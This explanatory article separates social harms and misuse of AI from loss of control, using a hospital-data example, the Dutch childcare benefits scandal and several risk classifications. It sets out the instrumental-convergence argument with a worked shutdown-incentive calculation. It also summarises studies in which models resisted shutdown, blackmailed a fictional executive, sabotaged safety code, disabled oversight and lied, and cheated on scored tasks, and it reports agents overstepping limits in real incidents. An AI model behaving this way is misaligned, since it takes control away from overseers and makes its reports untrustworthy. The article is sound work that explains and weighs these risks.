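# Social Harms from AI and Loss of Control: Who Worries About Which, and Why the Two Are Separated

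## What is the difference between social harm, misuse and loss of control?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks which usually take human intelligence, such as writing a letter, recognising a face or scoring a loan application. People have two different worries about it. One is what people and institutions do with AI. For example, a government uses it to watch its citizens, a firm automates jobs away, a criminal forges a voice, or an office installs a system that nobody there understands. The other is that an AI system might pursue aims of its own and the people who run it might lose control of it. Both worries are called "AI risk", and a politician or a company that uses the phrase may mean either.

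Researchers have not agreed on terms for social harm, misuse and loss of control. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a review and database whose current edition dates from March 2026, gathered 74 published schemes for classifying AI risks. It found the same word used for different problems and different words used for the same problem. One of its examples is "privacy", which can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to government surveillance, and the protections against the two have little in common.

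### The terms

Social harm is damage to people or institutions from AI that works roughly as its operators intend. Examples include surveillance, job loss and unfair decisions. Misuse can be malicious, when a person deliberately uses AI to harm others, or careless, when a person or organisation deploys AI without due care and causes harm that nobody wanted. Many authors use "misuse" only for the deliberate kind, so their counts and arguments about it exclude careless use.

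A chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a mailbox, without a person approving each step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, points out that without this approval, an agent's failure can cause harm before anyone has a chance to step in.

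Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals a system acts on and the goals its developers intended. A "goal" here is a pattern in the system's behavior and doesn't imply feelings or consciousness. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment more broadly, as a conflict with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users or society as a whole. This broader definition makes the two worries harder to separate. For example, a surveillance system that does exactly what the police want is misaligned with a society that objects to it, even though the police can control it.

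Operators control a system when they can adjust what it does or stop it. A control failure occurs when a system acts against its operators' instructions or limits, whether or not they can stop it. Loss of control is a control failure that the people responsible cannot reverse, or can reverse only at great cost. If an agent deletes a folder it was told to leave alone and a technician then switches it off, that is a control failure but not loss of control. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control about as strictly, and they discuss the everyday misbehaviour of present systems separately, under reliability. They also distinguish active loss of control from a passive form, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they stop exercising control. This can happen without any system disobeying anyone, so under the definitions used here it is closer to social harm.

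An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some experts think that loss of control could lead to such an outcome, and others find the idea implausible. The argument that it could relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals will have the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. But the term "existential risk" describes the size of a harm and not its cause, so a person with an engineered pathogen could also create one.

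### Four ways for records to leave a hospital

Suppose that a hospital's patient records end up on a computer outside the building. It could happen in at least four ways.

- **The theft.** A criminal directs an agent to break in and copy the records.
- **The slip.** The hospital gives an AI assistant access to every file and to the mail system. A doctor asks it to send one referral to an outside clinic, and it attaches the whole archive.
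- **The sale.** The hospital lawfully sells the records to a company whose AI system sorts people into profiles for advertisers.
- **The shortcut.** Staff ask an agent to improve the forecast of missed appointments and instruct it to keep patient data inside the hospital's systems. The agent copies the records to a rented server, because it can build a more accurate forecast there.

| | Who wanted the records to leave? | Did the system follow its instructions? | Could anyone stop it? | What would have prevented it? |
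|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | The criminal | Yes, the criminal's | The hospital, if it noticed the intrusion; the agent's developer, by closing the account | Better security at the hospital; an agent that refuses such requests |
| Slip | Nobody | Badly: it sent the referral and far more | The doctor, given a chance to check the message | Narrower access; testing; a person's approval for outgoing mail |
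| Sale | The hospital and the buyer | Yes | The hospital, at any time; the patients, only with a legal right to object | A law against such sales, or a duty to ask patients first |
| Shortcut | No person | No | Staff who can cut off its access, if they notice in time | Training that gives the agent a different goal; barriers that hold when an agent tries to cross them |

These events are much the same for the patients, because strangers now have their diagnoses. It is hard to tell the cause from the harm alone, and a remedy for one version can be useless against another. A more obedient agent would have avoided the shortcut, but it would not have prevented the sale, and it would have been more useful to the thief.

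*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future AI agents with general intelligence, poses catastrophic risks. It also argues that aligned AGI creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by humans, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly make such misuse more likely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think developers could in principle avoid this conflict by aligning AGI in ways that give no extra help to people with bad aims. They look to good governance for much of the remaining protection.

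The slip and the shortcut are easy to confuse from outside, because in both an AI system sends out data that no person wanted it to send. In the slip, nobody had told the assistant to leave the archive alone, and sending it did nothing for the assistant's task. In the shortcut, the agent crossed an explicit limit because doing so helped with its task. An investigator would need the exact instructions and a log of the system's steps to tell the two apart, and might still be unsure.

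The shortcut is a control failure, and it remains only that if an administrator cancels the agent's passwords that afternoon and the agent stops. If the agent had also copied itself to the rented server and kept working where the hospital could not reach it, the hospital would have lost control. In either case the hospital may be unable to get the records back, as it may be after the theft or the sale. Loss of control means that nobody can govern the system any longer, so irreversible harm is a poor sign of it.

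### A social harm with no agent in it: the Dutch childcare benefits

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model to select childcare benefit applications for its officials to check. The model was trained on past cases, and for several years its indicators included whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. It could only produce a score, and an official handled the application after that.

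Over many years, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded back their entire benefit over small paperwork errors. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality data was unlawful and discriminatory. A parliamentary inquiry published its findings, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that December, and the government resigned in January 2021.

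By the questions applied to the hospital, this case is mainly a social harm, with a good deal of careless use in it. Officials wanted to catch fraud, and nobody set out to bankrupt innocent parents. The model did roughly what its operators built it to do, and they could have switched it off on any working day, so better control of AI systems would not have helped. Banning nationality as an indicator would have helped, as would making repayment proportionate to the error. The model was also only partly to blame. Wrongful accusations began before 2013, and the authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law turned a missing document into a crushing debt.

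### Where four classifications draw the line

Several groups have tried to sort such cases systematically. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) started from the already common division between misuse risks, in which people use AI unethically, and accident risks, in which a system behaves in unintended ways. They objected that the division considered only the last step before the harm, when a person abuses the tool or the machine goes wrong.

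Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate this with the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers had switched off the emergency braking. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore added a structural perspective, for harms that arise from incentives and surroundings. By their test, a risk is structural if it would stay about the same even if any one person had behaved better. Job loss and the erosion of privacy can arise this way without an accident or obvious misuse.

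This gives social harm a proper place. It is less useful for loss of control, because "accident" covers both mistakes and shortcuts, and groups a car that misreads a junction with an agent that ignores an order. Carelessness is also hard to classify. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a forum post about existential risk ("x-risk"), one reader understood the post as a warning about disasters that are negligent but unintended, and placed these between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in the same thread that people do assign blame for an "accident" when a company has released the product. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them.

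Shah is also the first author, and Dafoe a co-author, of a scheme that breaks "accident" in two. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's approach to harms severe enough to damage humanity significantly, though they mean their four areas to apply to AI in general. They ask which actor, if any, has bad intent:

- In **misuse**, a user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's intent.
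- In **misalignment**, the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
- In a **mistake**, the system causes harm without knowing that it will.
- **Structural risks** arise among several people, organisations or systems, where no change to one person's behaviour or to one system's alignment or safety controls would have prevented the harm.

The theft, the shortcut and the slip fall into the first three categories. The classification depends heavily on the word "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues extend to cover a bias that a model has learned in training as a sort of instinct, and a model whose training has convinced it that a harmful act is good.

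The hospital's sale of records to the profiling company does not fit any of Shah and colleagues' risk areas. The company built its system for profiling, so nobody acted against the developer's intent, and the system did not disobey or make an error. The harm is not structural either, because the hospital could have prevented it by refusing to sell, though it might be structural if competition pushes every hospital to sell. The Dutch model is just as hard to classify, because it served the purposes of the authority that ran it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their areas overlap and do not cover everything. They group risks by the remedies that would work, and they set structural risks aside because these often need new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to supply.

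Bengio and colleagues have three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both unreliability and loss of control, so the slip and the shortcut again fall in the same category. The documented reliability failures they list include a smaller version of the slip, in which an agent exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool. Systemic risks come from the widespread deployment of AI, and the two they examine are effects on labour markets and on human autonomy. (The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for large-scale dangers from highly capable general-purpose models.) The sale is again hard to place, because the hospital wants money and does not aim at harm, nothing malfunctions, and one transaction is not widespread deployment. Bengio and colleagues cover only general-purpose AI, so a specialised scoring model like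 the Dutch one is outside their scope.

Slattery and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) or the University of Queensland, code each risk by the entity that causes it (human, AI or other), by intent, and by timing (before or after deployment). They extracted 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks and could code 1,480 of them, or 86%. Most of the rest gave too little information or did not meet their definition of a risk. They also sort risks by the kind of harm. The database's public page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, lists seven domains and 24 subdomains of harm, including privacy, malicious actors, and AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones.

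Under the causal codes, the theft from the hospital and the hospital's sale are both human, intentional and after deployment. Only the sorting by harm separates them, because it has a domain for malicious actors. The shortcut is coded as AI and intentional, because Slattery and colleagues count any expected outcome of pursuing a goal as intentional, even without malice. The slip resulted from both the broad access the hospital granted and the assistant's mistake, so the natural code is "other".

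That category holds 21% of the coded risks. It also includes risks whose original descriptions left unclear who or what was responsible, so the figure is not the share of AI risks with joint causes. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks emerge from a combination of human decisions and system behaviour, and they found that existing schemes rarely include much detail on how this happens.

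### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mean something else

People often call social harms "near-term" and loss of control "long-term". The labels have also stuck to two research communities: AI ethics, which centres on fairness, accountability and present harms, and AI safety, which centres on the behaviour of capable systems and on catastrophic risk. But when a harm arrives and what causes it are separate questions. (The timing code in the MIT database is a third matter, since a risk that arises after deployment may be a week away or a century.)

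Human choices can cause harm far in the future. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a possible threat to nuclear deterrence: AI might let one state track another's missiles and submarines so closely that the second state fears losing its ability to strike back and escalates first in a crisis. This could happen without any AI system misbehaving or taking part in the fighting. Small-scale behavior resembling loss of control, by contrast, has already appeared in laboratory tests. Bengio and colleagues report that when researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", the models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. The instruction practically invited this, so the tests are weak evidence about how models behave unprovoked.

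Social harms can also grow into threats to human survival. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) thought that the AI of their day posed no existential risk, but argued that its problems bear on later ones. A method that makes self-driving cars safe might carry over to far more capable systems, or it might fail to and leave people with false confidence. Fairness, accountability and transparency usually count as ethics, not safety, but Critch and Krueger thought they could eventually become matters of survival if AI came to have far more global impact, much as badly governed human institutions can endanger the public now. They also list economic displacement and human enfeeblement, which an ethicist would recognise as social harms, among the social conditions that could lead to catastrophe.

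The labels were a fair approximation while loss of control was wholly hypothetical. Bengio and colleagues still judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for it, but their evidence stops before December 2025 and so predates the incidents of 2026. Calling loss of control "long-term" is a forecast that systems will continue to lack those capabilities for a long time. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI systems by 2030, and they treat misalignment as a problem to start on now.

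## How could an AI system escape control if nobody misuses it?

The hospital's agent broke its instructions by taking a shortcut, though no criminal directed it. Some researchers think that similar behaviour in a far more capable agent could leave people unable to stop it. Their argument begins with how developers train AI systems, and critics dispute nearly every step after the first.

### From a test score to an agent that resists correction

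Training rewards what developers can measure. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a system attempts a task, a program or a person scores the result, and the training process adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The score stands in for what the developers want, but a system can score well without doing what they want. Suppose the hospital's developers score forecasts of missed appointments against last year's attendance records. An agent that finds those records and copies the answers will get a perfect score but be useless for predicting next month's missed appointments.

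In reward hacking, a system gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. People who doubt the rest of the argument accept that this happens. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who expect people to stay in control of AI, mention a boat-racing agent that learned to circle one area, hitting the same targets for points, and never finished the race. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues compare the problem to that of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat.

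A more capable agent has more ways to raise its score without doing what its developers intended. The boat could only steer, but an agent with a web browser and a set of passwords has many more options, and its developers won't have thought of all of them. They may also get no warning, because an agent that aims at a high score behaves identically to one that aims at accurate forecasts until it finds a way to get the score without forecasting accurately.

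The next step in the argument is instrumental convergence. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and resist changes to their goals. He called these drives "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalized the reasoning. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent continues to exist, and money and computing power help with almost any goal.

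Even a modest goal may not limit the resources an agent seeks. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep gathering resources to recheck its count, as long as it didn't have to give up anything it valued. He adds that an agent may have no reason to seek more resources if they are hard to get or its rivals already hold them.

Finally, oversight may fail. An agent with the wrong goal could have good reason to cooperate while people can still correct it, and Bostrom warns that its behaviour could change as soon as cooperation stopped serving that goal. Good conduct in tests would therefore be weak evidence of good conduct later. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a version of the argument which also assumes that AI systems might improve themselves until they far surpass people at planning and persuasion. Such a system could anticipate most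 attempts to stop it.

Stronger conclusions require accepting more of this argument. A control failure requires only an agent of ordinary ability and an opportunity. Loss of control also requires the agent to withstand people's efforts to stop it, and human extinction requires a great deal more.

### Why neither malice nor consciousness is needed

The argument that an AI system might resist shutdown doesn't depend on the system feeling anger or any other emotion. A chess program protects its queen because it wins more often with a queen on the board, not because it is afraid. An agent could protect its access to a server for the same sort of reason.

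Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might hold back. He points out that most people file a tax return, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it. They file because not filing would get in the way of other things they want.

An AI system can cause harm without malice if it is indifferent to something people care about. An agent scored only on its forecasts, for example, will give patients' privacy no weight in its choices unless somebody makes it do so. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, high intelligence would not guarantee that the agent came to value privacy, because more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and he argues that a system could have this skill even if there are moral truths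 that it fails to grasp or act on. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones training will produce.

### The shutdown incentive in numbers

Suppose an agent earns 10 points if it completes a task and nothing otherwise. There is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes. The agent can prevent this, but it loses 1 point for doing so. If it leaves the switch alone, it completes the task 80% of the time and earns 8 points on average. If it prevents shutdown, it always completes the task and earns 9 points. An agent that picks the option with the higher average will prevent shutdown.

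At a 5% chance of shutdown, leaving the switch alone earns 9.5 on average and preventing shutdown still earns 9, so the incentive disappears.

| Chance that someone switches the agent off first | Average score if it leaves the switch alone | Score if it prevents shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 9 |
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 9 |

In general, an AI system scores higher by preventing shutdown when the chance of shutdown multiplied by the value of the task is greater than the points it loses by preventing it. Even a small chance of shutdown can therefore create an incentive if the task is valuable enough. If the task is worth 100 points, the chance of shutdown is 5% and prevention still takes away 1 point, the system's expected score is 95 if it allows shutdown and 99 if it prevents it, so it again has an incentive to prevent it.

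The example assumes that the score depends only on the task, that prevention always works, and that the agent knows all these numbers and chooses the option with the higher average score. Present systems may not work like that. Developers could change the scoring to deduct 2 points for interfering with the switch. Preventing shutdown would then earn 7, and the agent would score higher by leaving the switch alone. But developers can only deduct points for interference they detect. If they catch it half the time, the average deduction is 1 point and the two options tie at 8. If they catch it less often, preventing shutdown has the higher average score.

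They could instead award points for accepting shutdown. An award of 5 would raise the average score for leaving the switch alone to 9, which is again a tie. An award above 10 would give the agent a reason to get itself switched off.

### What experiments have found

The evidence for reward hacking is strong. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at a set of AI research tasks, for example by interfering with how a program measured its work. In a broader set of tasks, it cheated in only 8 of 1,087 attempts. One possible reason for the difference is that o3 could see the scoring program in the research tasks. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this kind of behaviour matched the user's intentions, it answered no every time. METR had designed these tasks to measure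 ability, not to tempt a model into cheating.

Reward hacking can lead to worse behaviour. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave a model documents describing ways to cheat at programming tasks. They then trained it on tasks from the AI company Anthropic's own training that they knew it could cheat on. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to do things that nobody had rewarded. When they set it to work on the code of an AI safety project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. Because the researchers had supplied the knowledge of how to cheat, the experiment shows that this can happen in training but gives little evidence of how often it does. When the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely went away.

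Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, tested something close to the calculation above. They gave models a series of simple maths problems on a computer and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they finished. Several models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown even when told not to interfere, and one did so in up to 97% of runs. The rate depended on factors including how clearly the instruction was worded and where it appeared in the prompt.

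Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), two researchers at Google DeepMind, offered a milder explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* The models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and might have treated the first instruction as more important. When the researchers stated that allowing shutdown took priority, the resistance they had observed disappeared. This counts against a fixed tendency towards self-preservation, but it is less reassuring about deployment, where people often give conflicting instructions.

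The most widely reported experiment, described in *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), is also the most contrived. The researchers put 16 models in charge of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs. Telling models not to do such things made blackmail less frequent but did not end it. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to pursue their goals, and they knew of no such case in real use.

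Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticised this style of research in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compared it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, in which researchers relied on striking anecdotes and read human traits into what the animals did. They asked for proper control conditions and more caution with words such as "scheming". The criticism is strong where a scenario steers a model towards a particular behaviour, as the blackmail scenario does, but weaker against METR's counts, which came from ordinary test runs.

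One of Lynch and colleagues' own results also makes staged tests hard to interpret. In a variant of the blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 7% of the runs where it said it was in a test. An artificial scenario could therefore make models look either better or worse behaved than they would be in a real situation.

By the summer of 2026, there were also cases outside the laboratory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) examined three incidents, including the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, in which models from OpenAI or Anthropic acted against real systems in ways nobody had specifically authorised. One occurred during permitted cybersecurity testing, where a model is given an attacker's task from the start, but the incidents still show that agents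 can overstep their limits outside simulations.

### Is AI a normal technology?

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI will keep becoming more capable, and they set no limit on how capable it could become. But they deny that capability must bring power, the ability to change one's environment. They say that people who fear superintelligence give up on limiting the power of capable systems and try to make sure that powerful systems have the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would limit the systems' power instead, and they think the means already exist. Engineers and security specialists have long used audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and the rule of least privilege, which gives a user or program only the access its task requires. The agent at the hospital could not have taken the shortcut without a connection to outside servers.

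They also expect organisations to weed out dangerous agents routinely. If someone sent a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, and it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and have it redesigned long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, by which they mean that we don't know whether the true risk is zero, and that research could settle the matter. They compare it to an asteroid that seemed in early 2025 to have a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements resolved the doubt.

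The robot is easy to catch because it steals in plain view. An agent that behaves well only when observed would pass the same trial. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and note that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to help detect it. They may be right, but developers would have to solve the problem before relying on the trial. Screening is also already imperfect, since OpenAI was selling o3 while METR was recording its cheating.

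Their case for control also depends on their prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are wrong, an agent could get around controls by manipulating the people who operate them.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move from the claim that AI's effects will arrive gradually to the claim that AI is continuous with past technologies. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded part of the point about speed for misuse in May 2026, when they wrote in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter that grew out of their 2025 essay, that an attacker does not have to wait while organisations slowly adopt AI. The same seems true of an agent that acts outside its limits. They favour resilience, meaning many separate defences spread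 across society, over restrictions on what AI companies may release. The 2025 essay argues that defences such as better cybersecurity would protect against misaligned systems as well as criminals, and this part of their advice makes sense on either view of the risk.

### Could a language model do it?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argued that making them larger would not be enough. To plan, a machine needs a "world model", which predicts the results of its actions. On this view, an agent built on a language model would be unlikely to outwit its operators over months.

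But all the experiments above used language models, and agents don't need human-level intelligence to cross a limit. LeCun himself wants to build machines that plan with a world model to satisfy objectives, some of which engineers would fix so that training could not alter them. That might well be safer than what developers do now, but the engineers would still have to write objectives that match what they intend, which was Midas's difficulty. LeCun's criticism is mostly about when a very capable agent might arrive and how it would work.

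### How strong is instrumental convergence?

Several philosophers who have examined this step closely find it weaker than its reputation suggests. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes the claim that survival or resources would be valuable to an agent if it had them from the claim that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. A billion dollars would help Gallow with his aims, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire, because he would have to give up too much and would probably fail. Similarly, in the shutdown example, staying on is still worth something to an agent with a 5% chance of being shut down, but making sure of it isn't worth what the agent would have to give up.

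Gallow then asks what an ideally rational agent would do if we knew nothing about its desires. He models desires as numbers, one for every way the world could turn out, and draws them at random with no outcome favoured in advance. The agent is then equally likely to prefer either of any two options in a one-off decision. For every set of desires that favours staying on, for example, another favours being off.

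When the agent has more options or makes a series of decisions, it is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, keeping its present desires, and acts that give it more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. He concludes that the biases he does find offer at best weak support for the claim that superintelligence would probably end in catastrophe.

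Gallow knows that developers don't draw goals at random, but he assumes it for the sake of argument because Bostrom's case relies on our not knowing what a superintelligence would want. In practice, developers train agents to complete tasks, and a shutdown prevents most tasks from being completed, which could give agents a reason to resist it. But if training makes goals predictable, it may also make them harmless. In Gallow's example, an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by hoarding resources. The outcome depends on which goals training produces, and Gallow asks for more empirical work and less speculation.

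Other philosophers have found different gaps. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They argue that an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue anything it wants. This conflicts with Gallow, who finds a bias towards preserving desires. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, questions whether existing accounts of what it means to "promote" a goal can support the conclusions about danger. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider the objection that an agent might want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity, just as a state can seek power without destroying its neighbours. They are sympathetic to this objection and say the exact force of convergence arguments is still under investigation.

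None of this rules out the shutdown incentive in a particular agent. It does mean that nobody can derive the incentive from intelligence alone.

### Is human frailty the real danger?

Another objection, which Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct from statements in the press, is that AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings such as haste, greed and credulity. On this view, reducing those failings would reduce the threat. We have good reasons to reduce them anyway, so there is little need to spend much on studying machines that take over.

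This argument has considerable merit. At the hospital, somebody gave the agent access to a network it didn't need, and choosing a bad score is a human mistake too. But Swoboda and colleagues point out that the argument risks becoming trivial. One can trace any harm from technology back to some human mistake, and that doesn't help an engineer decide what to change. To find out which mistakes matter, someone has to study how a system might escape control, which is the research the argument was supposed to make unnecessary. The researchers also argue that people may be unable to overcome their failings well enough. If a superintelligence did threaten humanity, there might be only one chance to respond correctly.

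### Would there be many chances to intervene?

The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to the idea of an all-powerful malevolent computer is "don't build one." Swoboda and colleagues call the longer version the checkpoints argument, which holds that before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, hand over the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy and give it access to terrible weapons. They could stop at any of these points, and they could still switch it off afterwards. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning that AI posed an existential risk, though mainly through malicious use.

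Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints would offer little protection, because a superintelligence could make its own money, break into systems and place copies of itself where nobody could reach them all. Much of this follows from their definition of a superintelligence as far better than people at virtually everything. The checkpoints look much more effective against an agent that is merely skilled, since somebody can cancel its passwords and the owner of its rented server can unplug it. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether capabilities rise slowly enough for people to practise on agents they can still stop.

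The earliest checkpoint, deciding whether to build such a system, seems more promising to Swoboda and colleagues, but they doubt that developers would recognise a dangerous system before finishing it or that competitors would agree to hold back. New abilities have appeared in models without warning, and developers still understand little of how their models work internally. When the non-profit Future of Life Institute called in 2023 for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems, no leading company joined. (Uuk, the second author, works for the institute.) The companies' refusal came before incidents like those of 2026, so it is limited evidence of what they would do after one.

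## Why do social harms and loss of control call for different expertise?

If a company learned to build agents that always followed their operators' instructions, it would solve much of the problem of loss of control. But this would not help people whose government operates the agents, and it would leave some of them worse off. Conversely, a parliament that outlaws a surveillance programme does not make any agent less likely to break its limits.

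### What obedience does for a bad purpose

Whether a system obeys its operators and whether their purpose is good are separate questions, which gives four combinations.

| | The operators' purpose is good | The operators' purpose is bad |
|---|---|---|
| **The system obeys** | People get what they wanted, though careless instructions or side effects can still do harm | The harm goes ahead as planned |
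| **The system disobeys** | A control failure, like the hospital agent's shortcut | The plan may fail, or the system may do some other harm that nobody planned |

Research on control makes disobedient systems obey their operators. This is an improvement when the operators' purposes are good, but it can make matters worse when they are harmful. Laws, courts and elections influence the operators' purposes, but they don't make a disobedient system obey.

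Suppose a government wants to find the 1,000 people who organise protests in a city of one million. It buys a system that searches camera footage and phone records for suspects. The first version flags 99% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, so the police get a list of 990 organisers and 9,990 other people. They can't follow nearly 11,000 people, and only about one in eleven is an organiser. Engineers then cut both error rates to 0.1%, and the new list has 999 organisers and 999 other people.

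This is progress by the usual measures of accuracy, and it spares nearly 9,000 people a false accusation. But it also gives the police a list they can use. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, makes the same point about facial recognition, which can work perfectly and, when used maliciously, reliably marginalise the people it identifies.

An AI agent's obedience matters as well as its accuracy. Clerks and analysts in a surveillance office can refuse an order, work slowly or talk to a journalist. An agent that does their work and always obeys removes that obstacle. *Engineering a safer world* (2026), a LessWrong essay by a former risk modeller at what is now Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a similar effect inside AI companies, where fewer employees are left who could blow the whistle as AI does more of the research.

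An agent that ignored its instructions would be a poor remedy, because it might lose the list or add names to it. A developer could instead train its model to refuse such requests, which the government would see as a control failure and the developer as a success. But this protects the protesters only while the government depends on that developer. A government with its own model, or a downloadable one it could retrain, could remove the refusal. The refusal also gives a private company a say in what a state may do, and people who welcome that in this case may not in others.

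### Questions, evidence and remedies

| Problem | What people need to find out or decide | Evidence | What they can change | Who knows how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State surveillance | Who may watch whom, for what reason, and who can object | Contracts, court records, leaked documents, testimony from people under surveillance | Privacy law, procurement rules, limits on how long agencies keep data | Lawyers, legislators, auditors, civil liberties groups |
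| Job loss | Which workers lose jobs or pay because of AI, and who should bear the cost | Employment and wage records; comparisons between more and less exposed workers | Unemployment insurance, training, taxes, agreements between employers and unions | Labour economists, unions, employment ministries |
| Malicious use | What an attacker can do with the system that they couldn't do without it | Records of past attacks; trials that compare people with and without the system | Access limits, account monitoring, defences at the target | Security analysts, police, biosecurity specialists |
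| Loss of control | Whether an agent keeps to its limits when nobody is watching, and whether people can stop it if it doesn't | Staged tests, logs of real use, study of a model's internal workings | Training, evaluation, permissions, monitoring, the authority to shut a system down | Machine learning researchers, security engineers, accident investigators |

Two experts on surveillance can agree on every error rate in the example and still disagree about whether the police should have such a list at all. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, note that questions of power and legitimacy don't fit naturally into the language of reducing harm. Almost everybody agrees that loss of control would be bad, but they disagree about whether it will happen and what would prevent it.

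Malicious use looks closer to loss of control, since researchers study both by testing what a system can do. The big difference is in the record of past cases, which *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) discusses. An analyst can estimate the risk from a cyberattack by breaking it into steps, giving each step a probability and combining them. If half of an attacker's fraudulent emails get past the target's filter, one reader in 20 clicks on the link, and one click in five yields a working password, then one email in 200 succeeds. If an AI system wrote emails that doubled the number of clicks, one in 100 would succeed.

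Security specialists have a standard catalogue of attackers' methods and decades of records from which to estimate probabilities. Carlucci and colleagues point out that loss of control has no established list of steps and no catastrophic case to learn from, and that tests of how models tend to behave are too immature to supply probabilities. The absence of catastrophes so far is consistent with a tiny risk or with a large one that hasn't had time to cause one.

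The knowledge is also in different places. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* argues that the expertise needed to reduce harms often lies outside the companies that develop AI models. In the Dutch benefits scandal, for example, a welfare lawyer could have explained what an all-or-nothing repayment rule does to a family, while a model developer probably could not. For loss of control, the companies hold much of the evidence. The most capable agents run on their computers, which also store the logs and training records, so outside experts need access before they can use their expertise.

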